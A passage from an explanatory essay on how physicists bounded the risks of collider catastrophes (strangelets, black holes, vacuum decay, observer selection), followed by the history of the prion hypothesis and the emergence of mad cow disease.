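| Gold on iron, RHIC energy | 10⁶ | 0.1 | none | none |

The revised bounds are ten times tighter because the committee realised that, on its own assumptions, most strangelets made at RHIC would also move too fast to survive. It relied mainly on the first row, since theory favoured lower energies for making strangelets. But as the lunar collisions become more like RHIC's, the bound weakens from one in fifty billion to no bound at all, so the Moon is strong evidence only when combined with some theory.

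### Supernovae as a second detector

Dar and colleagues at CERN wanted a limit that did not depend on where in the debris strangelets form. They assumed the worst case, in which strangelets appear only at rest relative to the centre of the collision. Every strangelet made on the Moon would then be moving at nearly the speed of light, and essentially none would survive. So they turned to collisions in space, where cosmic rays occasionally hit each other head-on, as the two beams in a collider do.

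They counted only collisions between nuclei as heavy as lead or gold, at RHIC's energy or above, in which the products would move at less than a tenth of the speed of light. If *p* is the chance that such a collision makes a slow strangelet, the argument runs as follows:

1. Over ten billion years, these collisions would leave about 10⁻⁴¹ × *p* strangelets in each cubic centimetre of the galaxy.
2. A star like the Sun forms from gas that once filled about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres, so it would contain about 10¹⁶ × *p* strangelets.
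3. A strangelet would convert its star and release at least as much energy as a supernova. In a galaxy of 25 billion stars, about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × *p* stars would explode each year.
4. A typical galaxy has fewer than five supernovae per thousand years, and astronomers would have noticed a new type that added half as many again. This means that *p* is below 10⁻¹⁹.

At 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, the risk from RHIC over ten years was therefore below 2 × 10⁻⁸. If strangelets consumed stars too slowly to cause explosions, the extra light would still be noticeable, and the most pessimistic calculation based on that light put the limit at 2 × 10⁻⁶. Jaffe and colleagues thought these limits too cautious. They included iron nuclei and lower-energy collisions, and put the limit at about 10⁻²¹.

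### Kent's objections

Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, played devil's advocate. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), he argues that a bound is only as good as the assumptions behind it. To claim a risk below one in a billion, a physicist has to believe that the chance of any assumption in the calculation being wrong is about that small. A 1 per cent chance of error would therefore be alarming, even though in ordinary research a hypothesis with that chance of being right is often not worth pursuing.

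He also objected that strangelets might form only when two gold nuclei collide, and that such collisions are too rare on the Moon to set any limit on the risk. In space, he argued, strangelets might break up at lower speeds than Dar and colleagues assumed, or become harmless after absorbing hydrogen, the most common element. They might also last anywhere from a millionth of a second to a million years before decaying. Such a strangelet would have time to stop and start growing at RHIC, but in space it would decay before it could end up in a star.

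This last objection does not affect the Moon argument, because a strangelet on the Moon would have as much time to grow as one at RHIC. Strangelets could escape both bounds only if they were short-lived, or failed in space for some other reason, and also formed in a way that made the Moon's survival poor evidence about RHIC. Both assumptions are less likely to hold together than either is alone, though nobody could say how much less.

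Kent also raised a danger that both groups had dismissed. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless on Earth but might grow inside the Sun, where gravity would press nuclei against it. It could get there if someone reused parts of a particle detector in a spacecraft that later fell into the Sun. He thought the risk was small but said material that might contain strangelets would need careful handling.

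#### What counted as a comfortable margin

In the first version of their review, Jaffe and colleagues wrote that the second and third rows of the table left "a comfortable margin of error", although those rows allowed risks of one in 10,000 and one in 50,000 of destroying the Earth. Kent (2003) says in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that no sane person would offer such a figure as reassurance.

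In a note added in 2015, he guessed how the mistake had come about. If RHIC were almost certain to make a dangerous strangelet, the second row implies that about 10,000 would have survived on the Moon, and the Moon's existence would be practically impossible to explain. If RHIC had only a one in 10,000 chance of making one, then on average one would have survived on the Moon, with a 37 per cent chance that none did. The Moon's survival therefore rules out near-certain disaster at RHIC, but is only weak evidence against a risk of one in 10,000.

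Dar and colleagues made a similar slip when they concluded that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Their bound allows an average of one catastrophe in that time, which would mean a 63 per cent chance of at least one.

After Kent's criticism, Jaffe and colleagues removed the reassuring phrases from their paper in May 2000 and said that they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. They also conceded that under worst-case assumptions there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the risk. Kent considered this response scientifically adequate. He was more troubled that, as he understood it, the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the first version. Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version in April 2003.

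#### Multiplying by everyone alive

Kent's best-known argument converts the risk of killing everyone into an average number of deaths. With a world population of about six billion, a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸ corresponds to an average of 120 deaths, and the committee's weakest revised bound, 10⁻⁵, corresponds to 60,000. Kent argued that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as certainly killing the average number of people, and nobody would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people.

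He also compared the bounds with British rules on nuclear waste, which aim to keep the yearly risk of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million. Scaled to the world's population, that gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. He estimated that the limit falls to about 10⁻²² if future generations count too.

According to Kent, Alvaro De Rújula, who helped develop the supernova argument, told New Scientist that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Kapusta gives a better reply: somebody eventually wins a lottery, but if the laws of nature do not allow dangerous strangelets, RHIC could run forever without making one. That is a fair account of what the probability means, but it does not remove the problem, because people who do not know whether the laws allow dangerous strangelets still have to decide whether to take the chance.

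More importantly, Kent's figure of 120 deaths is an upper bound from the supernova evidence, and he did not present it as an estimate. He left the theoretical arguments out of the calculation, and wrote that if current theory is right, the risk is exactly zero.

The committee mainly replied that theory was enough. Several independent arguments would have to fail together, and the assumptions needed to get around the astronomical limits were "bizarre" or "highly contrived". Dar and colleagues also observed that someone can always invent a hypothesis to get around any argument. For instance, strangelets might stop being stable just below the mass of the Earth and so never destroy a star, but this would require the constants of physics to be tuned to about one part in 10⁴⁹.

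Kent was right that the evidence from the Moon and supernovae did not by itself show that RHIC was safe enough. The case for running it depended mostly on the theory of how collisions make particles. The astronomical evidence was only a partial check, because mistaken theory could also undermine the assumptions behind the astronomical bounds.

### The Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN would collide lead nuclei at about thirty times RHIC's energy. Cosmic rays that energetic are much rarer, and Dar and colleagues had already calculated that the safety margin would be about 50,000 times smaller. The upper limit on the chance of a catastrophe over ten years would then be roughly one in a thousand, and they recommended finding better arguments.

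*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) based its argument about strangelets mostly on data from RHIC. The hot-gas model had correctly predicted the proportions of particles produced there, including rare particles with three strange quarks. The model also implies that the LHC would be less likely than RHIC to make strangelets, because its fireballs would be at least as hot and their surplus of quarks over antiquarks would be less concentrated. RHIC had also collided copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size, and the model described those results too. This partly answered Kent's doubt about using iron to represent gold.

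They then calculated a chance of about 10⁻¹³ that a fireball would form an ordinary nucleus of ten nucleons at any point in the LHC's whole programme. A strangelet of that size should be harder to make. Multiplying this chance by six billion people, as Kent had done with the earlier bounds, gives an expected toll of less than a thousandth of a death. The figure depends on the model being right, and the chance that a safety argument is itself wrong may be much larger than 10⁻¹³. Ellis and colleagues proposed a first test of the model at the new energy, for which a thousand collisions of lead nuclei would be enough.

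For collisions between protons, physicists could rely more on evidence from cosmic rays. Each of the LHC's two main detectors would record about 10¹⁷ collisions in its lifetime. Cosmic rays with at least the equivalent energy strike each square centimetre of the Earth about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ times a second, or more than 3 × 10²² times across the whole planet since it formed. By that count, cosmic rays had already produced as many collisions as the entire LHC programme about 100,000 times over on Earth, and about a billion times over on the Sun. The totals would be lower if many of these cosmic rays are heavy nuclei, whose energy is spread over many nucleons.

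### Black holes and dense stars

The difference in speed between natural and artificial collision products mattered again for black holes. Jaffe and colleagues had quickly dismissed black holes at RHIC because, even on generous assumptions, gravity in a collision would be only 10⁻²² as strong as needed to form one. But in some theories with extra dimensions of space, gravity is much stronger at tiny distances, and the LHC might produce microscopic black holes.

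Physicists expect microscopic black holes to evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, a quantum effect that no experiment has directly detected. A black hole made from colliding quarks should also be able to decay back into similar particles. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, whose work Ellis and colleagues summarise, asked what would happen if both expectations were wrong.

Most of the black holes would have an electric charge. Cosmic rays would have made charged black holes too, and the Earth and the Sun would have stopped and accumulated billions of them. Neutral black holes are a harder case, because one made by a cosmic ray would pass straight through the Earth, while one made by the LHC might be slow enough to stay. Giddings and Mangano therefore turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast, neutral black holes.

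The outcome then depends on how quickly a trapped black hole grows. If space-time has seven or more dimensions, it would grow so slowly that the Earth would survive for billions of years. With five or six, it would grow fast enough to destroy white dwarfs and neutron stars well within their observed lifetimes, yet astronomers still see these stars. The polywater critics could have used a similar dilemma, but this one includes calculated growth rates and covers the awkward case in which natural and artificial products move at different speeds.

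### Later searches

Physicists also looked for strangelets at RHIC itself, using the STAR experiment. Magnets near the collision point sweep most charged particles aside, but a heavy strangelet with little charge would continue almost straight into a detector 18 metres away and deposit a large amount of energy in a narrow spot (*Strangelet Search in AuAu Collisions at 200 GeV*). The search concentrated on central collisions because these leave few stray neutrons that could be mistaken for a strangelet. Tang's *Strangelet search at RHIC* describes a preliminary sample of 100 million gold collisions and notes that the method could detect strangelets with much shorter lives than most earlier searches could.

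STAR found no strangelets. According to Ellis and colleagues, this result limited production to less than one strangelet per million central collisions, for lifetimes above a tenth of a nanosecond and masses above roughly 30 times the proton's. The AGS searches had set a more sensitive limit, but STAR's applies at RHIC's own energy.

RHIC began colliding gold nuclei in 2000, and the LHC began colliding lead nuclei in 2010. Neither collider is known to have produced a strangelet or black hole. The Earth's survival shows that its destruction was not nearly certain, but survival would also have been the most likely result if each machine had carried a one in 10,000 risk of destroying it.

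## Vacuum decay: when survival is weak evidence

Jaffe and colleagues also considered whether the collider could damage empty space. Physicists call space with every particle removed a "vacuum", but it still contains fields. One of them, the Higgs field, has the same strength everywhere and gives particles such as electrons their mass. It stays at that strength because any small change would require energy.

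The Higgs field may return to its current strength after a small disturbance even if that strength does not give it the lowest possible energy. A ball in a hollow halfway up a hill also rolls back after a small push, though the valley floor is lower. If the Higgs field has a lower-energy state at some very different strength, our vacuum is only metastable. Through quantum tunnelling, a system can occasionally cross a barrier without the energy to climb over it. A tiny region of space could therefore switch to the lower state by itself, or a violent collision might push it there. *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, a 2025 survey of experts, explains that the constants and forces of physics would be different inside the region. Ordinary atoms could not survive there.

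### The critical bubble

The new region would be a bubble, and its wall would cost energy because the field there has to pass through the high-energy values between the two states. Let σ be the energy of each unit of wall area (the wall tension), and ε the energy that each unit of volume releases when it converts. A bubble of radius *R* then has the energy

*E* = 4π*R*²σ − (4/3)π*R*³ε

Doubling the radius multiplies the energy needed to form the wall by four and the energy released by eight, so a large enough bubble always releases more energy than its wall requires. The bubble's total energy changes with radius at a rate of 4π*R*(2σ − *R*ε). Growth therefore requires energy when *R* is smaller than 2σ/ε, and the bubble shrinks; above that radius, growth releases energy and the bubble expands. In the table, radii are in units of σ/ε and energies in units of σ³/ε².

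| Radius | Cost of wall | Energy released | Total | What the bubble does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.6 | 4.2 | 8.4 | shrinks |
| 2 | 50.3 | 33.5 | 16.8 | balances, unstably |
| 3 | 113.1 | 113.1 | 0 | expands |
| 4 | 201.1 | 268.1 | −67.0 | expands |

The critical radius for vacuum decay is 2σ/ε. To build a bubble of that size, a collision would have to supply the energy in the second row, 16πσ³/3ε². A bubble that tunnels out of empty space has no energy supplied to it, so its total energy must be zero. It therefore appears at a radius of 3σ/ε, already large enough to expand. The energy it releases then drives the wall outward at nearly the speed of light.

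This formula assumes a thin wall, which is accurate only if the two states have nearly the same energy. The lower state of the Higgs field could have far less energy than the present one, so Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, solved the field's equation numerically. Small disturbances still dissolved and large ones still expanded. The least energetic critical disturbance needed about 500 joules in a region a few billion times narrower than a proton. That is roughly the energy a 50-kilogram person gains by falling one metre, and over 200 million times the energy of a proton collision at the LHC.

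### What the Higgs boson and top quark imply

Whether a lower-energy state exists depends on how the Higgs field behaves at strengths far beyond any that physicists have produced. They extrapolate to those strengths using the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles and forces. In that theory, the top quark, the heaviest known particle, lowers the energy of a very strong Higgs field.

According to *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026), our vacuum is fully stable only if the top quark's mass is below 171.53 ± 0.42 GeV (1 GeV is slightly more than the mass of a proton). The combined measurement from the LHC's two largest experiments is 172.52 ± 0.33 GeV, which favours a metastable vacuum by a little under two standard deviations. Other methods of determining the mass give values between about one and 2.6 standard deviations from the boundary. *Constraining the real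 singlet extension of the Standard Model* (2026) also finds that current measurements cannot rule out stability. All of this assumes that no undiscovered particle affects the vacuum's stability at higher energies.

If the vacuum is metastable, it should still last an extremely long time. *A new connection between WIMP dark matter and the hierarchy problem* (2025) defines its lifetime as the time by which a bubble has probably formed in an observer's past light cone, the region of spacetime from which light could have reached the observer. In *On the renormalization-group analysis of the SM*, Bednyakov, Fedoruk and Kazakov (2025) estimated the chance that a bubble has already formed in ours. The chance of one forming at any given place and moment contains the factor e^(−8π²/3|λ|), where λ measures how strongly the Higgs field interacts with itself. At its most negative, λ is about −0.014,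 which makes the factor about 10⁻⁷⁹⁵. Accounting for the size and age of the observable universe multiplies the chance by about 10²²⁰, giving a final estimate of 10⁻⁵⁷⁴, with an uncertainty of 152 in the exponent. Raising the exponent by three times that uncertainty would still give a chance of only 10⁻¹¹⁸.

The exponent is very sensitive to the method. The simplest version of the same calculation implies that the vacuum should have decayed long ago, and the next most accurate gives 10⁻²¹⁹. *Higgs criticality in and beyond the Standard Model* (2024) estimates the vacuum's lifetime at 10⁹⁸³ years, with an error range from 10⁵⁵³ to 10²³⁹³. In *Revising the full one-loop gauge prefactor in electroweak vacuum stability*, Baratella, Nemevšek and colleagues (2024) found that earlier physicists had counted some vibrations of the fields incorrectly. Correcting this raised the estimated likelihood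 of decay by a factor of about a million, which would ruin most safety arguments but here changed the exponent only from −877 to −871.

### Hut and Rees count the collisions

A vacuum that would last this long by itself might still decay in a collision. Igor Kobzarev, Lev Okun and Mikhail Voloshin worked out the consequences of a metastable vacuum in 1974. In *Spacetime and vacuum as seen from Moscow*, Okun recalls reassuring himself by thinking of all the collisions in the early universe. A fellow physicist objected that nobody had collided two lead nuclei.

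Hut and Rees (1983) answered with evidence from cosmic rays in *How stable is our vacuum?* A bubble expands at the speed of light, so any that had formed in our past light cone would already have destroyed us. Every cosmic-ray collision in that region therefore counts as a safe test. Hut and Rees found that about 10⁴⁷ collisions of heavy nuclei comparable to RHIC's had occurred there. RHIC would add 2 × 10¹¹, so the simple natural-experiment argument puts the risk at no more than 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

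That figure is for iron nuclei. Jaffe and colleagues assumed that nuclei as heavy as gold are 100,000 times rarer, and a collision needs two of them, so the limit for gold is 10¹⁰ times weaker, at 2 × 10⁻²⁶. Protons had also collided often at energies above 10⁸ TeV, about seven million times the energy of the LHC's proton collisions. The difference in speed that complicated the Moon argument does not matter here, because a bubble would expand however fast it was moving.

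The true number of collisions may be much higher. Strumia points out that cosmic rays must be densest near the objects that accelerate them, which would multiply the number of highest-energy collisions by a factor between 10⁶ and 10⁵⁹, depending on what those objects are.

But a collision with enough energy would not necessarily start a bubble, a point that Sher credits to the physicist Peter Arnold in *Precise Vacuum Stability Bound in the Standard Model*. Strumia calculates that a critical bubble contains at least about 1,000 Higgs particles in a smooth arrangement, and two colliding particles are about as unlikely to produce that as empty space is to decay by itself. This is a separate reason to think colliders are safe. It also means that the cosmic-ray record is weak evidence about a machine that could bring a thousand high-energy particles together at one point. Strumia estimates that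 this has never happened in nature at the necessary energy, and he describes his own designs for such a machine as "futuristic and unrealistic".

### What a clean record shows

Our existence proves that no vacuum-decay bubble has reached us, but it is much weaker evidence that bubbles are rare, because a bubble that reached us would have left nobody to notice. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, imagine that vacuum decay sterilises a typical part of the universe every 10,000 years. Almost no planet would last long enough for observers to evolve, but any observers who did evolve would find no bubbles in their past, just as we do. Astronomers could not check for bubbles elsewhere, because the light from a bubble would arrive at the same moment as the bubble.

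This observer selection can also distort the record of lesser catastrophes. Suppose a catastrophe strikes half of all planets and prevents observers from evolving on nine-tenths of those it strikes. Out of 100 planets, observers then evolve on the 50 that escape and on five that were struck. Only five of the 55 inhabited planets, or 9 per cent, have the catastrophe in their past, although the true chance was 50 per cent. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a toy model to argue that observers tend to underestimate such risks. Nobody survives vacuum decay, so the share of inhabited planets with a bubble in their past is zero whatever the rate of decay.

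Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues against the idea that survival is a biased guide to risk. Survival is more probable if a danger is rare than if it is common, which is normally enough to make it evidence that the danger is rare. The disagreement is about whether survival still counts as evidence when nobody could have observed anything else.

### The date of the Earth

Tegmark and Bostrom solved this by using the date of the Earth's formation, which could have turned out differently. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, later than many other habitable planets. If bubbles were common, most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier, because fewer regions of space would have survived long enough to produce later planets.

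Let τ be the average time between bubbles at a given place, so that the chance of escaping them for a time *t* is e^(−*t*/τ). Tegmark and Bostrom multiplied an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each date by this chance. The result shows when observers should expect their own planet to have formed. The time observers need to evolve does not affect the result, because it reduces the survival chance of early and late planets by the same factor.

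If τ were one billion years, a region would be 60 times more likely to survive for 5 billion years than for 9.1 billion. If τ were ten billion years, it would be only 1.5 times more likely. The date of the Earth's formation therefore rules out values of τ below 2.5 billion years at 95 per cent confidence, below 1.6 billion at 99 per cent and below 1.1 billion at 99.9 per cent, so bubbles reach a typical place less than about once in a billion years.

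This almost restores Hut and Rees's result. At the 99.9 per cent limit, an average of about a dozen bubbles could have reached a typical place since the Big Bang, so the limit for iron collisions at RHIC weakens by the same factor, to 2.5 × 10⁻³⁵. A decay rate ten times higher would weaken the RHIC limit only another tenfold, and would make the Earth's late formation far more surprising.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

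- Bubbles have arrived at a roughly constant rate.
- The estimated dates of planet formation are about right. Tegmark and Bostrom thought that errors here could change the results by 20 per cent.
- We can treat the Earth as a random choice from all inhabited planets.
- The catastrophe has natural causes and is permanent, so the limit does not cover nuclear war or engineered diseases.

The limit is probably too cautious because it assumes that a region's risk stays constant over time. Jordi Miralda-Escudé pointed out to Tegmark and Bostrom that the past light cone contains more space and time as the universe ages. If bubbles form at a steady rate per unit volume, a region's chance of survival therefore falls more steeply, as e^(−(*t*/τ)⁴), and Earth's late formation is stronger evidence that bubbles are rare.

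Tegmark and Bostrom originally applied their argument to other catastrophes too, but Kent's *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* identified a mistake. An asteroid can destroy a planet only after the planet exists. Early-forming and late-forming planets therefore have the same chance of surviving long enough for observers to evolve, so the date the Earth formed is not evidence about the rate of impacts. A vacuum bubble is different because it would also destroy places where planets had yet to form. In their revised paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thanked Kent and used the Earth's formation date only to put a limit on the rate of vacuum decay.

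Kent also disputed the paper's overall limit on accelerator disasters, one in 10¹² a year, described there as "reassuringly small". This limit assumes that nature produces dangerous events at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do. Under the Brookhaven committee's more cautious assumptions, the ratio might be only ten, which would raise the limit to one in 10¹⁰. Even the original figure was 1,000 times the risk Kent had derived from British rules on nuclear waste.

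### Which arguments escape observer selection

The effect depends on whether anyone would still be here to see the evidence if the danger were real.

| Evidence of safety | If the danger were real | Observer selection |
|---|---|---|
| No bubble in our past light cone | Nobody would be here | Complete |
| The Earth and the Sun have survived cosmic rays | Nobody would be here | Complete |
| The Moon has survived cosmic rays | People might be here to see the damage | Partial |
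| Other planets and distant stars have survived | People would see the damage | Slight |

Tegmark and Bostrom note that if any planet from Mercury to Neptune had become a black hole or a lump of strange matter, we could still detect its gravity. Astronomers also see many stars more than ten billion years old. This evidence would be biased only if the same cause had also destroyed the Earth, or if the dying object had thrown out strangelets or black holes that reached us. The Moon is close enough for that to be a concern, but the survival of white dwarfs and neutron stars in distant parts of the galaxy is much safer evidence. Even if the destruction spread from star to star, as long as it travelled more slowly than light, astronomers could see it as growing dark spheres.

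Observer selection also weakens part of the case against Donahoe's warning about polywater. If natural polywater had converted the oceans, no chemists would have been around to discuss it, so the survival of the oceans was weaker evidence than his critics assumed. The critics also observed that polywater had touched ordinary water in the laboratory without converting it, and observer selection does not weaken that evidence.

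## Prions and mad cow disease: a doubted mechanism that was real

Prion diseases had victims long before scientists could explain them. By contrast, nobody has ever seen a strangelet or a vacuum bubble, and the samples of polywater turned out to be contaminated water.

European farmers have known the sheep disease scrapie for more than 200 years. An infected animal itches, rubs off its fleece against fences, wastes away and dies. By the eighteenth century farmers knew it was contagious and shepherds isolated sick animals, according to *How an Infection of Sheep Revealed Prion Mechanisms in Alzheimer's Disease*. In 1951 Australian patrol officers came across a fatal brain disease among the Fore people of eastern Papua New Guinea, who called it kuru after the trembling it causes. The disease spread because the Fore ate their dead at funerals, and deaths fell in the decades after they stopped.

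William Hadlow, an American veterinary pathologist, noticed in 1959 that the brains of kuru victims had the same microscopic holes as the brains of sheep with scrapie. Researchers could already transmit scrapie by injection, so he suggested trying the same with kuru in primates. Carleton Gajdusek's group at the US National Institutes of Health injected chimpanzees, which fell ill about two years later. The group then transmitted Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a rare human dementia, the same way. Researchers blamed "slow viruses" for all three diseases, and *Human prion diseases and the prion protein* quotes a description of the agents as viruses that dates from as late as 1973.

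### An infection without genes

The scrapie agent was hard to inactivate. In the 1930s, a vaccine against another sheep disease gave scrapie to hundreds of animals because it was made from infected sheep tissue, and the agent had survived treatment with formaldehyde. In 1967, Iain Pattison and colleagues reported that the agent resisted both heat and formaldehyde, which inactivate most viruses, as *From Prion Diseases to Prion-Like Propagation Mechanisms of Neurodegenerative Diseases* recounts.

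Tikvah Alper, a radiation physicist in London, used radiation to find out what the scrapie agent was made of. Ionising radiation is more likely to hit a large target than a small one, so the dose needed to destroy an agent indicates its size. Her results implied a particle about a tenth the size of the smallest known virus. She also tried ultraviolet light at wavelengths that DNA and RNA absorb strongly. Doses that would have inactivated a virus left the scrapie agent infectious. Raymond Latarjet's group in France later found that the agent was most vulnerable to wavelengths that damage proteins.

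This result was shocking because every known pathogen reproduced by copying nucleic acid. A gene's sequence determines the order of the amino acids in a protein, and Francis Crick's "central dogma" held that sequence information does not pass from one protein to another. A protein that multiplied without a gene seemed to require such a transfer.

John Griffith, a mathematician, suggested three ways around the problem in *Nature* in 1967. In the second, which is close to the modern theory, the host already makes the protein from its own gene, and the infecting copy changes only the shape of the copies it touches. Griffith compared the infecting protein to a condensation nucleus, which works like the ice crystal that starts freezing in supercooled water. No sequence information passes between proteins, so this doesn't violate the central dogma, and *Types and Strains* quotes his remark that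 there was "no reason to fear" for molecular biology. When Crick restated the dogma in 1970, he mentioned scrapie as an unsolved problem for it.

Other explanations were still reasonable. Theodor Diener had discovered viroids, tiny naked loops of RNA that infect plants, and he recalls in *Of Viroids and Prions* that he proposed a similar RNA as the scrapie agent. An earlier claim of an infectious protein had also been wrong. *Yeast Prions* describes how Wendell Stanley crystallised the tobacco mosaic virus and took it for an infectious protein, but other chemists soon found that the crystals contained RNA.

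Alper's measurements had weaknesses too. *Kuru*, a memoir of the American programme by one of Gajdusek's colleagues, says that investigators there confirmed the radiation results but warned that the size estimates were probably too small. Robert Rohwer found that boiling destroyed most of the infectivity and that the agent's reputation for toughness came from a very small resistant fraction.

### Prusiner names the prion

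Stanley Prusiner, a neurologist in San Francisco, found that the agent stayed infectious after treatments that destroy nucleic acids but not after treatments that destroy proteins, according to *Viroids, Satellite RNAs and Prions*. In 1982 he published the findings in *Science* and coined the word "prion", from "proteinaceous infectious particle".

These experiments showed that the agent needed a protein, but not that a protein was enough. Prusiner's paper left open the possibility of a small nucleic acid inside a protective coat. Many colleagues nevertheless thought he had named the agent before establishing what it was.

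His group isolated a protein, now called PrP, from infected brains and read part of its sequence, which made it possible to look for the gene. If PrP belonged to a virus, the infectious material should have contained the gene. In 1985 Prusiner and Charles Weissmann, a molecular biologist in Zurich, found it in the host's own DNA, and *RNA as the stone guest of protein aggregation* adds that the infectious material lacked it. Healthy animals also make PrP, so the difference between the normal and the infectious protein had to arise after the cell had made it, as Griffith had proposed.

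### How a misfolded protein multiplies

In the simplest version of the theory, one misfolded protein meets one normal protein and converts it, and both then convert others. The chemist Manfred Eigen found that this scheme worked only with unrealistic reaction rates. *Mathematical Modeling of Protein Misfolding Mechanisms in Neurological Diseases* adds that the scheme could not reproduce the long incubation periods of prion diseases.

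A later model, nucleated polymerisation, does better by assuming that misfolded proteins are stable only in groups. *Generalizing a mathematical model of prion aggregation allows strain coexistence and co-stability* describes its stages:

1. A cluster of misfolded proteins larger than some minimum size, the nucleus, enters the body or forms there by a rare accident.
2. Normal proteins attach to the ends of the cluster and take on its shape, so the cluster grows into a fibre.
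3. The fibre breaks, and each piece has ends of its own where more proteins can attach.
4. Pieces smaller than the nucleus fall apart into normal proteins, and cells also clear away some of the larger ones.

Growth alone cannot cause a runaway, because one long fibre still has only two ends. Breakage multiplies the ends, but too much of it leaves pieces too small to survive. Let *g* be the number of proteins a fibre adds each day, *b* the rate at which each joint between neighbouring proteins breaks, *n* the smallest stable size and *μ* the rate at which cells clear fibres. While normal protein is plentiful, the number of fibres grows at a daily rate of

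√(*gb*) − (*μ* + *bn*)

The critical condition is that this rate is positive, or equivalently that the reproduction number is above one. The table uses values invented for convenience: 100 proteins added a day, a minimum size of five and a clearance rate of one a day.

| Breakage rate per joint per day | √(*gb*) | *μ* + *bn* | Growth rate per day | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 1.05 | −0.05 | dies out |
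| 0.2 | 4.5 | 2 | 2.5 | multiplies |
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 4 | multiplies fastest |
| 4 | 20 | 21 | −1 | dies out |

A drug that made prion fibres more fragile could therefore speed up the disease or stop it, depending on how fragile they already were.

The same balance explains why an infection can fail. *There Is No Safe Dose of Prions* uses a simpler model, in which each prion produces new ones at one rate and disappears at another. The reproduction number is the first rate divided by the second. If it is above one, the chance that a single prion dies out without establishing an infection is one divided by the reproduction number, and the chance for a larger dose is that fraction raised to the power of the number of prions. With a reproduction number of 1.1, a single prion dies out 91 per cent of the time, a dose of ten dies out 39 per cent of the time, and a dose of a hundred almost never does.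 No dose is certain to be harmless, because even one prion sometimes establishes an infection.

### The contaminant that nobody found

Sceptics suspected contamination, as Derjaguin's critics had. A purified sample contained roughly 100,000 PrP molecules for every infectious dose, so a rare virus could have been the infectious agent and the protein merely a product of the disease. Detlev Riesner and others spent years searching purified prions for a nucleic acid, but found only fragments too short to be the genome of any known virus.

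A deeper objection was that prions didn't seem to explain scrapie's many strains, which keep their own incubation times and patterns of brain damage when researchers pass them through genetically identical mice. Virus strains differ because their genes do, but if prions were all made of one protein with one sequence, it was hard to see how they could carry these differences. Alan Dickinson in Edinburgh proposed a "virino", a small nucleic acid wrapped in the host's own protein, which would explain both the strains and the role of the host gene.

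Weissmann's group bred mice without the gene for PrP and reported in 1993 that they did not develop scrapie after being injected with it. Mice with one working copy of the gene fell ill much later than normal mice. The prion theory had predicted this, since a prion needs normal protein to convert. The experiment ruled out PrP as a mere by-product of the disease, but it did not rule out Dickinson's virino, because a virus that used PrP to enter cells would also have failed to infect mice without it.

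The shape of the protein explained the strain problem. In 1996 Prusiner's group passed two human prion diseases through mice that all made the same PrP. When an enzyme digested the exposed parts of the protein, the remaining fragments were one size in mice with the first disease and another size in mice with the second, as they had been in the patients. The same sequence could evidently fold in at least two ways, and each fold reproduced itself. An experiment with yeast gave cleaner evidence in 2004. Researchers let a pure yeast protein form fibres at 4 °C and at 37 °C, then put the fibres into yeast cells. The two kinds of fibre produced different strains, although no nucleic acid had carried the difference.

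Prusiner received the Nobel Prize in 1997, before anyone had made an infectious mammalian prion from purified protein. His group reported the first in 2004. They used bacteria, which have no PrP gene, to produce part of the mouse protein, then formed it into fibres and injected them into mice. The mice fell ill after one to two years. Critics objected that the mice had been engineered to make large amounts of the same fragment and might have fallen ill without the injection.

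A stronger experiment followed in 2010, when Jiyan Ma's group at Ohio State University made prions from PrP grown in bacteria, a synthetic fat and RNA from healthy mouse liver. Ordinary mice fell ill within about five months. Doubters could still attribute the disease to the RNA, though RNA from a healthy liver was an unlikely source of a scrapie virus. In 2012 another group made infectious prions without any nucleic acid.

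Since 2021, electron microscopes have shown the atomic structure of prion fibres from infected animals. Each protein lies almost flat, like one rung of a ladder, and the exposed rung at the end serves as a template for the next protein. The proteins fold differently in different strains.

Laura Manuelidis, a neuropathologist at Yale, continued to argue for a virus after most of her colleagues had stopped. Disputes about details are now more common. *Heterogeneity and Architecture of Pathological Prion Protein Assemblies* argues that prions do not grow simply by adding single proteins to the ends of a fibre. Aggregates of similar size can differ greatly in how infectious they are, and they seem to consist of small units that can separate and reassemble. Pictures of finished fibres cannot settle how prions grow, because they do not show the order in which the pieces joined. Researchers also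 disagree about which helper molecules prions need inside the body and how prions kill nerve cells.

The sceptics were wrong about the agent, but until the 1990s they had good reasons for doubt. They asked for an experiment that could distinguish a protein from a hidden virus, and for a long time nobody could do one. Treating their doubts as grounds for thinking the disease harmless would have been a much worse mistake, because infected sheep and people were dying whatever the agent was.

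### Feeding cattle to cattle

In November 1986 pathologists at Britain's Central Veterinary Laboratory recognised a new disease in cattle. The animals became nervous, overreacted to noise and touch, and had trouble moving their hind legs. Their brains had the same kind of holes as the brains of sheep with scrapie. The disease became known as bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease.

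Rendering plants cooked slaughterhouse waste, including cattle remains, into meat-and-bone meal, which feed companies added to dairy calf feed because it was a cheap source of protein. When an infected cow was rendered, some of the agent survived the cooking and reached many other animals. Most cattle showed no symptoms for about five years, so several rounds of infection had probably passed before anyone noticed the first. Kuru had spread among the Fore through the same kind of cycle of infection.

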